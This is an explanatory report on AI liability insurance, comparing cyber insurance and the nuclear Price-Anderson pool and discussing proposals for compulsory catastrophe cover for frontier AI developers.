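OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurance companies that a business owns to insure itself. A captive can simplify a company's finances, but it rarely provides an independent check because the developer is paying itself.

Insurers might influence developers through the businesses that use their models. After paying a claim, an insurer can usually take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss. But OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid it over the previous 12 months. If a hospital paid OpenAI $200,000 a year and its insurer paid a $5 million claim for harm caused by the model, the insurer could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. The limit has an exception for intellectual property claims but not for injuries.

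### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the main case for insurers as private regulators in a 2012 article, *Outsourcing Regulation*. They argued that an insurer has to do much of what a regulator does, such as assessing how harm happens and deciding which precautions are worth taking. Unlike a regulator, it loses money when it gets these judgments wrong. It also does some of a court's work when it investigates claims.

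There is good evidence that insurance makes companies safer in some industries. Michigan used to pay for cleaning up leaks from underground fuel tanks. When it stopped, gas stations had to buy private insurance, and insurers charged more for risky tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated in 2011 that the change reduced leaks by more than 20 percent.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little to reduce risk. If an insurer pays for safety research, a rival may use the results to offer that insurer's customers a lower price. Insurers also underprice risks to win customers, and some advise companies on avoiding liability rather than harm.

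The record of cyber insurance supports the skeptics. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked customers shallow questions about security and often reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance more attacks. Allen accepts most of this and blames poor data and the lack of any way to verify customers' answers. That explanation is plausible, but AI insurers also start with poor data and no way to verify answers.

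Past claims are a poor guide to AI because the products change so quickly. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. They want insurers to set prices using tests of the current system, much as a cyber insurer might hire someone to try to break into a customer's network. AIUC works this way, requiring customers to meet its own safety standard and having outsiders test them every quarter. But AIUC emerged publicly only in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025), so it is too early to know whether its customers have fewer accidents.

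Licensed auditors might make such tests more trustworthy. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that lets the state license up to five organizations to verify AI systems, starting in July 2027. A company that passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues it. Gabriel Weil, who also proposed punitive damages for catastrophic risk, objects that developers would choose and pay their own auditors, as banks did with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer that relies on an audit could at least lose its own money if the audit is wrong.

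For now the skeptics seem closer to right about ordinary AI policies, where several insurers compete, individual limits are low and the policyholder usually can't change the model. The case for insurers as regulators is stronger when one insurer covers a few companies against very large losses. Trout notes that an insurer gives more attention to one large policy than to many small ones with the same total. An insurer without rivals also keeps the benefit of any safety research it pays for.

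### One fault, thousands of claims

Insurance depends on most customers not having an accident at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million through its AI system. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, usually between 80 and 120. It can collect a little over $100 million in premiums and stay solvent.

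Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that a fault in it will hurt all of them at once. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a hundred. It would need $10 billion on hand, and adding customers who use that model would increase the amount.

Real customers fall between these cases, but Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI. Risks such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page call for better technical controls, and insurers have long refused to cover deliberate wrongdoing.

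Even Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, who support AI insurance, advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model from ordinary policies until someone finds a way to share those losses. That would protect insurers, but the policies would not cover the part of the risk that the model's developer is best placed to reduce.

### What the nuclear industry had to buy

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy the insurance that was available and limited their total liability. The government originally promised to pay up to $500 million beyond what private insurance covered. Congress later replaced that promise with an industry-funded pool for commercial power plants.

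| Layer | Who pays | Amount in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required insurance | The plant's insurer | $500 million for each site |
| Industry pool | Every reactor operator, after an accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or nearly $16 billion in total |
| Above the cap | Nobody automatically; Congress decides | No fixed sum |

Operators would pay into the pool only after an accident used up the damaged plant's own insurance, in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million per reactor. This has never happened. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million.

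The pool gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. The required insurance comes from American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what its inspectors find. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has inspectors at the plants, so it is hard to say how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurance.

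Price-Anderson makes it easier to collect damages but does not guarantee payment. The insurance covers anyone legally responsible for the accident, so a victim does not have to work out whether the operator or a supplier was at fault. If the commission declares an accident extraordinary, operators also give up several defenses, including the argument that they were not careless. It did not declare Three Mile Island extraordinary. About 2,000 people later sued, blaming illnesses on the radiation, but their suits failed because they could not show that they had received a large enough dose.

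### Trout's version for AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, like the insurance nuclear plant operators must carry. Trout agrees but thinks a poorly designed requirement would be nearly useless. If the law made many AI companies buy perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes and compete for customers on price. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own.

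Trout would require only the few developers of the most advanced models to carry insurance, and only against specified catastrophes, such as an attack on critical infrastructure or the use of a model to make a biological weapon. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. It could not buy that cover from an insurer it owned, or accept a policy that excluded those catastrophes.

Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit. Trout expects hardly anyone to offer more than $500 million of cover.

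The developers would therefore probably have to insure one another. In a mutual, the policyholders own the insurer and share any surplus, so they have a reason to pay for safety research that helps all of them. If the developers refused to set one up, Trout would have the government force insurance companies to provide the cover together, probably at a higher price. Rival developers might be reluctant to show one another their safety problems, and a mutual they controlled might be lenient with its largest members. Requiring the insurer to have a high financial rating would discourage it from charging too little.

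Allen doubts that the nuclear model transfers easily to AI, because reactors are few and in known places, while AI models run inside thousands of unrelated businesses. This objection applies more to Allen's own proposal, in which the government would help cover businesses' losses from a widespread model failure, than to Trout's, which would insure only the developers. There are even fewer developers than reactor operators.

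Another difficulty is that few AI developers would share the losses. About 95 reactors share the nuclear pool. Allen reports that Trout, Koyejo and colleagues sketched an AI pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, on top of about $500 million of private insurance. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe $4 billion after a disaster. Google could pay that, but a company that was losing money might not be able to, and the accident could scare off the investors it needed.

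If a developer worth $20 billion caused a $1 trillion disaster, $20 billion of insurance would let it pay for only 4 percent of the harm instead of 2 percent. The premium would be far below the cost of the risk to the public, so most of the safety benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions for coverage. Trout argues that precautions against insurable catastrophes would probably also make larger ones less likely.

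The scheme would need a different liability rule from the one most AI plaintiffs now face. In earlier work, Trout proposed that developers be strictly liable for a narrow set of catastrophes, up to a limit, and that victims be able to sue only the developer. Insurers would then know whose conduct to inspect. Strict liability matters because courts applying a negligence rule often judge a company by what its industry normally does, so an insurer that covered the whole industry could reduce its payouts by keeping normal precautions modest. Ramakrishnan argues for negligence on the ground that strict liability can drive useful products off the market, but this argument is weaker when the rule covers only catastrophes and the law caps the developer's liability.

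Congress would also have to define precisely which catastrophes are covered. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya, which the US government blamed on Russia, shut down computers at the drug company Merck. Merck's insurers refused to pay about $1.4 billion, arguing that the attack was an act of war, and the last of them settled only in January 2024.
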